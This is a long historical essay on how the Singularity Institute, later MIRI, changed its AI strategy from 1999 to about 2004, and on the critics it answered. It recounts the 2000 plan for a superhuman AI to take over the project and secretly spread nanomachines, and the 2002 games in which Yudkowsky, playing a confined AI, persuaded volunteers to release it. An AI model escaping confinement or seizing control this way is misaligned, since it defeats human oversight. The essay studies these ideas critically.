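# How early AI safety organizations changed their strategies, and why

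## The organizations, their records and how to judge a change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they meant to build such an AI themselves. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning to create a smarter-than-human mind through technology. It took its present name in January 2013. In May 2024 it published a plan to convince the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, according to Timelines' *Timeline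 of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

The organizations changed strategy several times between those two dates. Some changes may have followed from evidence, others from who was funding the organization or who had just left it. Telling these causes apart requires documents from the time and a fixed set of questions.

Four other early organizations make useful comparisons. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, looked at the Singularity Institute around 2010 and was not impressed. Yet Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, later became one of MIRI's largest funders. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and became known for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that brought academics into the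 discussion of AI risk. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to build advanced AI itself. Its safety research accelerated the following year, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks.

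The Singularity Institute's early plans started from a seed AI, a program that is at first less able than a person and whose job is to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at making the next one. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply on definitions, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that this was attractive because the builders need to reach only some limited level of intelligence, after which the program can keep improving its own source code without an upper bound.

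He expected a hard takeoff, in which the AI would rise far beyond human ability within hours or weeks. An AI could quickly absorb a great deal of computing power and rewrite its own code, and its basic elements would run at two billion steps a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. (This compares only serial speed. A brain partly compensates by running billions of neurons at once.) Together, seed AI and hard takeoff gave a tiny charity reason to think it could decide the future. If only the seed needs building, a few good programmers might manage it, and if the takeoff lasts weeks, nobody else has time to catch up or correct a mistake.

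The goals the program starts with are therefore important. Yudkowsky argues on his website that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep those goals. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A mind with bad goals would tend to keep them for the same reason.

Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for humanity. Under the 2001 definition, besides being harmless, a Friendly AI would work roughly within humanity's moral frame of reference and could become at least as philosophically enlightened as any mind derived from humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical essay from June 2001, Yudkowsky tried to describe the design such an AI would need.

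Alignment is the later and wider name for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI took up the word in late 2014, when more academics were entering the field. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined it more loosely as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", and listed "Friendly AI" as another name for the same research.

### Four statements of purpose

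American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to its returns from 2000 to 2022. Each charity states its purpose on the form. Timelines has transcribed MIRI's statements, which changed three times.

| Tax years | Purpose as stated | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing |
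| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support for new research and for a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The research community again, and better odds that humanity survives future technology |
| From 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Research, public awareness, advice and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence |

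In 2000 the Institute planned to create the AI itself. By 2010 it was working on the theory as well as on the AI. From 2013 the wording no longer specifies who will create the AI. The organization's job is to make sure it turns out well, and building is mentioned only as the last item on a list.

The dates in the table are a poor guide to when anyone changed their mind, because tax returns can lag behind changes in strategy. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) already gave the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", two years before the tax return did. The lag is much longer in MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024. It lists a paper on how to verify international agreements about AI development among the year's work, but the same page keeps the 2013 statement of purpose, including the clause about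 building a superhuman AI if necessary. The page also still promises advice to "researchers, leasers and laypeople", presumably a slip for "leaders", which has gone uncorrected for eleven years because people copy the paragraph forward without rereading it.

The word "Friendly" in the first row may well reflect what the founders thought in 2001, because an organization writes its return for 2000 after the year has ended. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a rather different ambition, an AI that would enhance itself to the level where "it can decide what to do next".

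### Which records to trust

The best evidence of why an organization changed course is what its members wrote before they knew how things would turn out. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced his plan to a mailing list in *SITE* and gave 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, assuming work started soon. A historian of the Institute writing in 2011 would have been tempted to omit that date. From February 2000, much of the argument moved to SL4, a mailing list where the Institute announced its plans and other people disputed them in dated posts.

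Early documents can also be unreliable, because people go on editing them. Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete within eight months, and a surviving copy has a last-modified date of April 2001. An archived copy of the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a bulletin to SL4, gives donors an intelligence.org address to write to, although the organization's website moved to that domain only in February 2013. Someone has presumably replaced the addresses throughout the archive. That change is harmless, but it shows that an early date on a page does not guarantee the wording is equally early. Where the exact words matter, a copy with its own capture date is safer.

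Tax returns are as good a source of evidence about money and staff as the posts and plans, because an officer signs them under penalty of perjury. But they are slow to reflect changes in an organization's purpose, as the table shows.

The next kind of source is the recorded conversation, in which the organization is still making a case, but an outsider chooses the questions and the answers can bring up things that aren't in any plan. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, talked with Institute staff and learned of a "Persistent Problems Group", which was to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition. He posted the conversation to a GiveWell mailing list that April. The group does not appear in the strategic plan of August 2011.

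Retrospectives are the least reliable sources, at least on motive. Their writers know which projects survived, and they leave out the others or present them as preparation for what came later. Often they are also asking the reader for money. The 2011 plan is a mild example. Its opening letter describes the Institute as "a leader in studying the impact of advanced artificial intelligence" since 2000, but the goal in the 2001 announcement was to design, develop and teach a seed AI. The plan's history section covers the publications, the annual conference and the discussion site LessWrong. It omits Flare, a programming language that the Institute began developing in 2001 to help create a superhuman AI and cancelled in 2003. Lists of achievements don't usually include failures, but someone who read only this one would think the Institute had been doing the same thing all along.

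Recollections can also be wrong about plain facts. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, wrote that $118,000 had been stolen in 2010, but the tax return for 2009 dates the discovery of the theft to November 2009. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay that the supporter Joshua Fox posted around the time of the renaming, listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a member of the Institute's board in the years up to 2010. Fox took the dates from Wikipedia. A commenter who had seen the board's minutes replied that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of that time.

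Later accounts are still useful because some reasons were private and nobody wrote them down at the time. They are most credible when they go against the writer's interest. Yudkowsky's website calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", and there is no reason to doubt that he changed his mind. But the remark leaves open when and why he did, and it slightly discourages readers from consulting the documents that would show this.

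Chronologies such as Timelines' index the other records, so they share those records' faults. The Timelines chronology is less complete after November 2021, as its compilers warn. Its January 2024 entry describes MIRI as shifting towards "more rigorous theoretical work", but entries dated a few months later cover a new policy research team and the departure of MIRI's theorists.

### Five questions

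Documents can't settle why a group changed its strategy, but asking the following questions about each change makes it harder to accept the organization's own explanation, or a cynic's, without checking it.

1. What reason did the organization give at the time, and was the information new? An argument that has been in print for ten years may be perfectly sound, but it cannot explain why the organization moved this year and not nine years ago. Something else has to account for the date.

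2. Had anyone made the same case earlier, and how did the organization answer? Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for limits on dangerous technologies, AI included, in the year of the Institute's founding. The Institute's view for years was that AI's benefits and the pressure of competition would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. MIRI now wants such a treaty. Either enforcement has come to look easier or the alternatives have come to look worse, and a good explanation has to say which.

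3. What changed at the same time in money, staff or audience? ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the tax returns, shows contributions of $25.8 million in 2021, most of it from two gifts of cryptocurrency, and $1.6 million in 2022. MIRI turned towards governments and the public in 2023. Someone who saw only the fall might suspect a hunt for new donors. But MIRI ended 2022 with net assets of $23.8 million, more than four years' spending at that year's rate, so an empty bank account was not the cause.

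4. Did outsiders with the same information move the same way? GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks and still did not think the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, so believing in the danger did not commit anyone to believing in the plan. Agreement needs as much care as disagreement. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, cites MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk. When those two organizations agree, that is less than two independent judgments.

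5. Had the organization said beforehand what would change its mind? Most say only that they are open to it, as GiveWell did in 2010. The target date of 2010 in Yudkowsky's plan was closer to a real test, because it told readers when to start doubting, though the announcement did not add what he would do if the date went by. A commitment of this sort matters because almost any outcome can look like support for the new strategy once the people in charge have chosen it.

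An organization can have three kinds of good reason to change its strategy. The first is a new argument, or an old one that somebody there has finally understood. The second is a failed attempt, which counts for more if the attempt was serious. If three people tried a project for a year with little money, its failure may show only that three people and a year were not enough. The third is an outside event, such as the release of a far more capable AI system, if it bears on a belief behind the strategy. An event that makes AGI look nearer is a reason to hurry, but choosing which strategy to pursue takes a further argument.

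An organization can also change its strategy for social reasons. A donor may prefer one kind of project, the person who ran a programme may leave, a new audience may reward a certain message, or the staff may defer to a colleague whose judgment they trust more than their own. Any of these could lead to a change whether or not the new strategy is better.

A single change can have both. In July 2017 MIRI said that it would put relatively little work into its machine-learning research over the next year, because two researchers had left and a third had taken leave. Those staffing losses alone are not evidence about the quality of the research. But when people leave because they have stopped believing in the work, their departure is some evidence about the programme. Similarly, deferring to a colleague who has better reasons is sensible, but those reasons should be on record, in the colleague's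 words and dated before the decision.

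## From building AI as fast as possible to making it safe first, 1999–2003

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, thought he saw a route from a new programming language to an AI that could improve itself. He developed this idea into *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. He proposed building a smarter-than-human AI by 2010 and founding an institute to pay for the work. Within three years he had given up most of the plan, first because he thought the AI would be cheaper to build than he had expected, and then because he no longer believed it would automatically be good.

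### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky wanted a smarter-than-human mind in place by the deadline to prevent a war that would kill everyone. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to make such a war possible. He guessed that the world had until 2010 and thought 2005 would be a safer deadline.

He argued that no single project could afford to build a mind, so other people would have to do most of the work. The institute would write the core of an AI system, called Aicore, and give away the source code, as the makers of the Linux operating system had done. Outside programmers would then add modules for particular subjects, such as a company's cash flow. The first application would be an assistant for programmers that would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He expected businesses to want it because, by his figure, information technology made up half of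 American capital spending. Learning to understand programs would also bring the AI closer to understanding its own code.

The programming language, Flare, would come first. Flare programs and their data would both be in XML, a general format that makes it easy to attach notes to anything, so an AI could label each piece of code with its purpose. Yudkowsky could have written early versions of Aicore in an existing language, but Flare was much easier to build and explain than an AI, and a success would bring in volunteers and credibility.

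He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and didn't expect Aicore to have many users for at least four. That left six years for the AI to learn to optimize its own code and for a central project to turn the best version into a true seed AI. He called all these estimates "wild guesses" and admitted that they made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt look unrealistic.

The last stage was to be quick and secret. The institute would rent a supercomputer, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars, and run the finished program. Once the AI was smarter than people, it would take over leadership of the project. It might develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement. Microscopic machines would then spread unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The public would find out only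 then.

This plan depended on rich supporters in Silicon Valley and very little attention from anyone else. Yudkowsky wanted "no interference from politicians" and no television programmes about the Singularity, though he doubted this was possible. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted to oppose them and, if that failed, to evade the rules. The project could move to Australia or China, keep copies of its work offshore, or go underground with anonymous contributors. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, now asks governments for the kind of ban he was then preparing to evade.

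He did include some precautions. Because a late version of Aicore might take off by accident, its goal system was to have almost all the safeguards of a real AI. He also thought that spreading AI through the whole economy could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. These dangers came from AI still less able than people, or from the upheaval it would cause. The goal he described for the final seed AI was "better thinking".

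### The first revision: a small private team

The open-source plan lasted eight months. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his technical essay on designing a seed AI, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. According to Timelines, he marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September, five weeks after the Singularity Institute was founded.

In a note at the top of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. A private research team would design it in three stages. The Institute did not intend to make the AI open source, and it might not need an AI industry. If seed AI turned out to be harder than expected, the Institute could fall back on the old plan.

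In January he had argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, but by September he thought one small team might manage it, based on his own revised design. Nobody had built anything in the meantime that could test the new estimate. The Institute also had reason to welcome it, because it was a new charity that could pay only a few people. The estimate could have been right, but someone outside the Institute should have checked it.

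Yudkowsky later remembered this change differently. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of autobiographical posts now on LessWrong, places the end of the open-source project in 2001 and presents it as the one adjustment he made after he stopped assuming that AI could not be dangerous. The note at the top of the plan, where he gives cost as the reason, is better evidence because he wrote it at least seven years closer to the event.

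Work on Flare continued after the plan that had called for it ended. In a July 2001 mailing-list post in *PROJ*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that the Singularity Institute wanted the language partly for features an AI would need and partly because programmers needed better tools. Flare was still to be open source. Its leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, answered only to the Institute's board, and according to the Institute's project page, the team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. Timelines gives no reason for the Institute's cancellation of Flare in 2003, but the language had lost its main uses by then. There was no AI industry for it to start, and Yudkowsky had decided that he was not ready to write the AI.

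### Why a superintelligence seemed bound to be good

MIRI (2024) describes its founding assumption as the belief that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. Two years before the Institute existed, Yudkowsky had already stopped counting on a moral AI to be kind to people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He accepted that the whole human race might die and still called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". A year later, in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors".

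Telling him that the AI might kill everyone was no use, because he had already allowed for that. His confidence rested on an argument about what is right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs the 1997 version from memory, roughly as follows.

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others (life has meaning) or none is.
2. If none is, every choice has the same value. This possibility can't favour one choice over another, so we can ignore it and act as if life has meaning.
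3. People have argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning is, so the question is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could answer it.
4. A superintelligence that worked out what is right would do it.
5. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is. With so many lives at stake, it should happen soon.

The same reasoning applied to the objection that the AI would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was right, in which case the AI should do it, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was no objection to building the AI.

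The second step is a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *V* be how much better it is, in that case, to build the AI than not to. The expected advantage of building it is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

As long as *p* is above zero, only *V* determines whether the total is positive. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assigns zero to the case where life is meaningless. "Life is meaningless" meant here that no argument could move every possible mind to act. People in such a world would still care whether they lived, so by their values, the outcome of an AI killing them would be a large negative number.

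The fourth step contains the same mistake. Yudkowsky had assumed, without ever writing it down, that by "right" people mean a reason that would compel any mind. A mind clever enough to find such a reason would have to obey it. But if people mean something else, such as what humans value on reflection, an AI could understand it perfectly and have no motive to act on it.

He knew the standard objection that a statement about what ought to be done can follow only from another such statement, never from logic alone. He answered that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were mysteries that humans could not solve and that might involve new physics. A superintelligence would have to solve them, which he saw as another reason to build one quickly.

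### How the belief gave way

The first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls wondering whether some people would prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was then funding the Institute, probably would. Such people had a reason to support a rival project that respected their wish, but the argument was supposed to leave nobody with a reason to fight over the AI. Yudkowsky therefore decided to add a fallback morality for the AI to follow if it found no meaning by itself.

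This left all five steps intact. But to write the fallback, he had to work out what it means for an AI to have a goal, in terms a programmer could use. He had not needed to do this under the old argument, because it left morality to the superintelligence.

*Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, came out of this effort and is the best record of how far Yudkowsky had got. He wrote that failure could do unlimited harm and that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also discussed a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone in the process. He replied that people recognize this as unfriendly because of complicated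 machinery in their own minds, and that an AI which fully understood that machinery might not need crude rules.

He kept part of the old view in that reply, since he still seemed to treat understanding human judgement as much of what an AI would need in order to share it. He also hoped for an AI that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and whose philosophy people would trust over the programmers' own. Unlike in 1997, the AI would now start from human ideas of friendliness, including not killing people, and improve on them.

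In 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life had no meaning. The book's tone is more alarmed than that account suggests, and its opening pages give no sign that he thought the case unlikely. He may have written more gravely than he felt, or he may later have been unfair to his younger self, as people often are when they tell conversion stories.

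His plans changed less than his subject. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money, and he kept repeating his old arguments against government control of technology. The policy chapter in *Creating Friendly AI* fits this, since its headings give regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology) a minus sign and selective support a plus.

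The fourth step came in 2002 or soon after. That April, Yudkowsky had circulated a paper on how human intelligence is organized, and a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design was too close to a human mind. He replied that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. In the story, a physical effect forced a certain outcome, and so forced whatever earlier events would lead to it. The effect had no thoughts or wishes, but it produced results as reliably as a clever planner would.

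Human intelligence, natural selection and the device in the story each pushed the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores each outcome, and it picks the actions that lead to high scores. Improving the model makes the AI better at reaching high-scoring outcomes but does not change the function, so this account contradicted his earlier expectation that intelligence would provide the goal.

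He later concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run", presumably because the AI would have been told to prepare for a purpose but never given one.

The optimization argument shows that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, but not how likely a bad goal is under a particular method of building it. Yudkowsky had been willing to accept a superintelligence built by any method that worked, so his old strategy needed the fourth step to hold for every superintelligence, and a single possible exception was enough to defeat it. The argument also changed the value of speed, since building an AI early is an advantage only if the AI is a good one.

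In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he then decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build the AI. The clearest statement of his new rules from around that time is a December 2004 post to SL4, in which he wrote that he had once thought he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now thought that making the AI safe meant using only methods whose workings he understood, fitting them all into one complete theory, and avoiding changes to the AI's own code that were merely likely to be sound.

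### What changed when

The sources disagree about when the change happened. MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem "around 2003". LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final realization in 2003, while *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who were there have corrected him once. Yet the Institute's tax return for 2000 includes "Friendly" in its statement of purpose, and the long book on the subject dates from 2001.

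Most of the conflict over when the shift happened goes away if it was several changes. Yudkowsky began working on the AI's goals in the second half of 2000, if he is right that Atkins was already funding the Institute at the time. By June 2001, making the AI Friendly was a central part of the Institute's published work, so the Institute took up the problem before 2003. The belief that the AI might turn out well without that work ended in late 2002 or 2003, and with it the plan to start coding at the first opportunity.

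Two posts from those months show how much stayed the same. On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research on making humans smarter, but that it needed at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A reader who quotes this message under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote it before or after his change of mind. Either way, he still saw himself in a race against faster computers. On 30 April 2003, according to Timelines, he told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". The Institute still intended to build the AI itself, but now the theory had to come first.

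### An argument with no experiment behind it

When Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002, he had known about the objection about deriving an "ought" for five years and had dismissed it, so the objection alone can't explain the timing. A more likely explanation is that he had spent two years trying to specify an AI's goals, which helped him see what the objection implied for a machine. The story about the science fiction device rests on his memory alone, but the 1998 and 2004 posts record what he believed before and after it.

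Others had made the case before Yudkowsky did. In the 2004 post he recalled that members of the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, had pressed him about whether superintelligences would be benevolent. Even earlier, his parents and others had told him repeatedly that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans and argued against it. He later suspected that this habit had set him up to make the opposite mistake about AI, where his critics were closer to the truth. Bill Hibbard's criticism of the Institute in 2003 came too late to have started the change.

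Money played a small and rather odd part. Atkins seems to have influenced the first doubt only because Yudkowsky did not want to mislead him, and nothing in the 2008 account suggests that Atkins asked for a change. Yudkowsky said that admitting "I'm not ready to write code" lowered his standing among AI researchers. But the Institute gave up little work by waiting, since it had no AI program close to running and in 2003 was still looking for the programmers to write one.

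Few others who knew the argument drew the same conclusion. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never seen another AI researcher change a plan to take account of safety. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the 2008 post that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in winning with an AI that isn't safe. Both can be right, because if Legg's estimate is correct, a less careful team would probably win with a dangerous AI, and one small institute's caution would not prevent that.

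No experiment settled any of this, though Yudkowsky came closest in 2002, when he twice played an AI trying to talk a volunteer into letting it out of confinement. Timelines records that both volunteers let him out. The result is a reason to doubt that people could keep a badly designed AI confined, but it is not evidence about whether intelligence leads to good goals.

He also had not said in advance what would change his mind about that. In 1998 he had written almost the opposite, that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of the darker outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. He had named a condition only for the smaller revision of 2000, when he kept the open-source plan in reserve in case seed AI proved harder than it looked. By 2004 he did think the whole job was harder, because the AI also had to be Friendly. He did not go back to the open-source plan, presumably because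 it would have given everyone self-improving AI, which he now saw as "a technology easily capable of wiping out the world".

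## The plan to build a Friendly AI in-house, and its early critics

In May 2004 Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, sent its first bulletin to SL4. In it, the Institute announced that it aimed to produce the world's first AGI, a Friendly seed AI. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The Institute was looking for major donors to match $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and one supporter had pledged $2,000. The gifts listed for March and April totaled $8,600, plus $280 a month from regular donors.

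Between 2003 and 2010, several people told the Institute that this was a bad plan. They took superhuman AI as seriously as the Institute did, and MIRI has since accepted parts of their criticism.

### What the AI was to want

Yudkowsky described the AI's goal the same month in an essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, which here is box B.

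To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further with other people. This is easier when the person is only missing facts. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded, so his volition does not include the murder.

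The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agreed. A strong, clear wish among 10% of people might block a weak, confused one among 60%, so Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote. A wish would also count for less if the AI could not predict it reliably or if people today could not understand it. The AI would need far more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves came to treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

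In 2003 Yudkowsky had argued against giving the AI its programmers' own morality. He reasoned that America in 1900 was barbaric by today's standards, and that people now will almost certainly look barbaric to their descendants. An AI that fixed one generation's values in place would end that kind of progress.

Yudkowsky thought choosing the goal was only moderately hard, and that the hardest part was specifying any goal so that the AI would pursue what the programmers meant. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He called the remaining problem, keeping the goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but MIRI's mathematicians were still working on it ten years later.

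### Why the project did not start

The Institute had a rule that it would not begin a project that might threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that the result would be good for everyone. According to the bulletin, the design for the AI's intelligence was nearly complete, but the theory of Friendliness needed much more work. The same paragraph also gives a looser condition, that the theory be "complete enough to allow project initiation". This condition is looser because the people who want to start can always decide that a theory is complete enough, even without a proof.

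The theory was a long way from either standard. In 2003 Yudkowsky had written that the theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations the AI could perform. He agreed it was "alarming" that he did not have the full specification. He expected the 2004 essay to stay current until late June, then added a note saying it had been current for two days. That December he wrote that nobody can say how difficult a problem is until they know exactly how to solve it. If so, the Institute could not tell its donors how long the work would take.

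The standard was also extremely demanding. In *What I Think, If Not Why* Yudkowsky asked for a guarantee that the AI's values would survive a billion successive changes to its own code. Testing each change and finding it probably safe would not be nearly enough. Suppose each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance of getting through a billion changes intact would be

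(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^−1000,

which is zero for every practical purpose. This is why he wanted a proof.

The Institute never had to choose between the rule and a project that was ready to go. With two people and $10,000, it could not have built an AGI in 2004 with or without the rule, so the rule barely constrained it. It had more freedom in 2008, when it funded someone else's AGI project that had no such proof.

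### Hibbard's case for politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute was ignoring who would own the AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Corporations would build them for profit and governments for power, whatever the researchers wanted. Only a strong public movement, he argued, could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. The Institute's guidelines would not restrain companies or governments, because words like "valid" and "good" had no strict definitions and a company could interpret them as it liked.

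Yudkowsky replied within a day that Hibbard's recommendations made sense only under a very different picture of AI, which he broke down into six assumptions.

1. AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has access to much the same theory.
3. There is no seed AI or hard takeoff, so everyone's AI improves at about the same rate and no "first" AI matters.
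4. Anyone can give an AI any morality they choose.
5. A government official can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Officials can find features of the design over which builders and society have conflicting interests, and resolving those conflicts is worth more than any skill the builders would have brought to the job.

He disagreed with all six. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident. In his view, someone who set out to build an AI that served only their own company would not understand enough to make it obey, and would die with everyone else. He also thought that no rules he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the rules themselves.

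Hibbard has turned out to be right about the computers and their owners. Yudkowsky's fifth point has also held up, since nobody can yet inspect an advanced AI system and certify that its goals are good. His argument was much weaker on motives. He doubted that anyone able to master Friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. He still more or less assumed that sufficiently intelligent programmers would be good, although he had just given up that assumption about sufficiently intelligent AI.

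Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, thought the disagreement depended on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves gradually, governments and outside reviewers have time to act, but if it improves in weeks, they don't. Hibbard replied that he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and a superintelligence, so regulation could wait until machines showed real intelligence. He also thought secret projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their large computers. He considered a ban on AI technically impossible and politically unlikely, so on that point he was no closer than Yudkowsky to MIRI's present position.

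Hibbard proposed a safe AI that would learn to promote human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could satisfy this goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent AI would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it would never occur to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Yudkowsky had the better argument, because an AI could understand that a mannequin is not a person and still prefer mannequins if its training had rewarded smiles.

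Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about politics. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard replied that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

The new goal did not satisfy him either. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the Institute could beat Google, IBM or the Defense Department to AGI. If it did, he argued, the American government would take over the project, as it had suppressed a Wisconsin professor's work on an encryption device after the professor applied for a patent in 1977. He also asked what would happen if humanity's wishes did not agree. The AI would then safely shut itself down, and somebody else would build a different one. The shutdown would not protect people from other AIs, so the Institute still needed some way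 to deal with those.

### Wei Dai's alternative

In 2004 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested on SL4 that the Institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", studying human cognition, and planning for human intelligence amplification once the technology existed. He later proposed a more specific plan to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional intelligence, and to try to delay AI until they were old enough to work on it.

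The Institute's standing answer to the point about amplification appeared in its May 2004 bulletin. It argued that AI was easier to start on than, for example, connecting brains to computers, and that a small organization could make more difference to it. AI would also probably arrive first, so anyone who wanted a good outcome had to make sure it was Friendly. With more money, the Institute would have supported other projects too.

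This is a reasonable answer about timing. If anyone had known how to select embryos for genius by 2010, the first of those children would now be about sixteen. But Wei Dai also wanted to slow AI down, and the Institute took the speed of AI as given. Nor did it give a reason against warning people, which a small charity could afford to do. As a sideline to the AI project, the Institute was planning a website that summer, timed for the film *I, Robot*, to explain why Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would not make AI safe.

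### Goertzel and OpenCog

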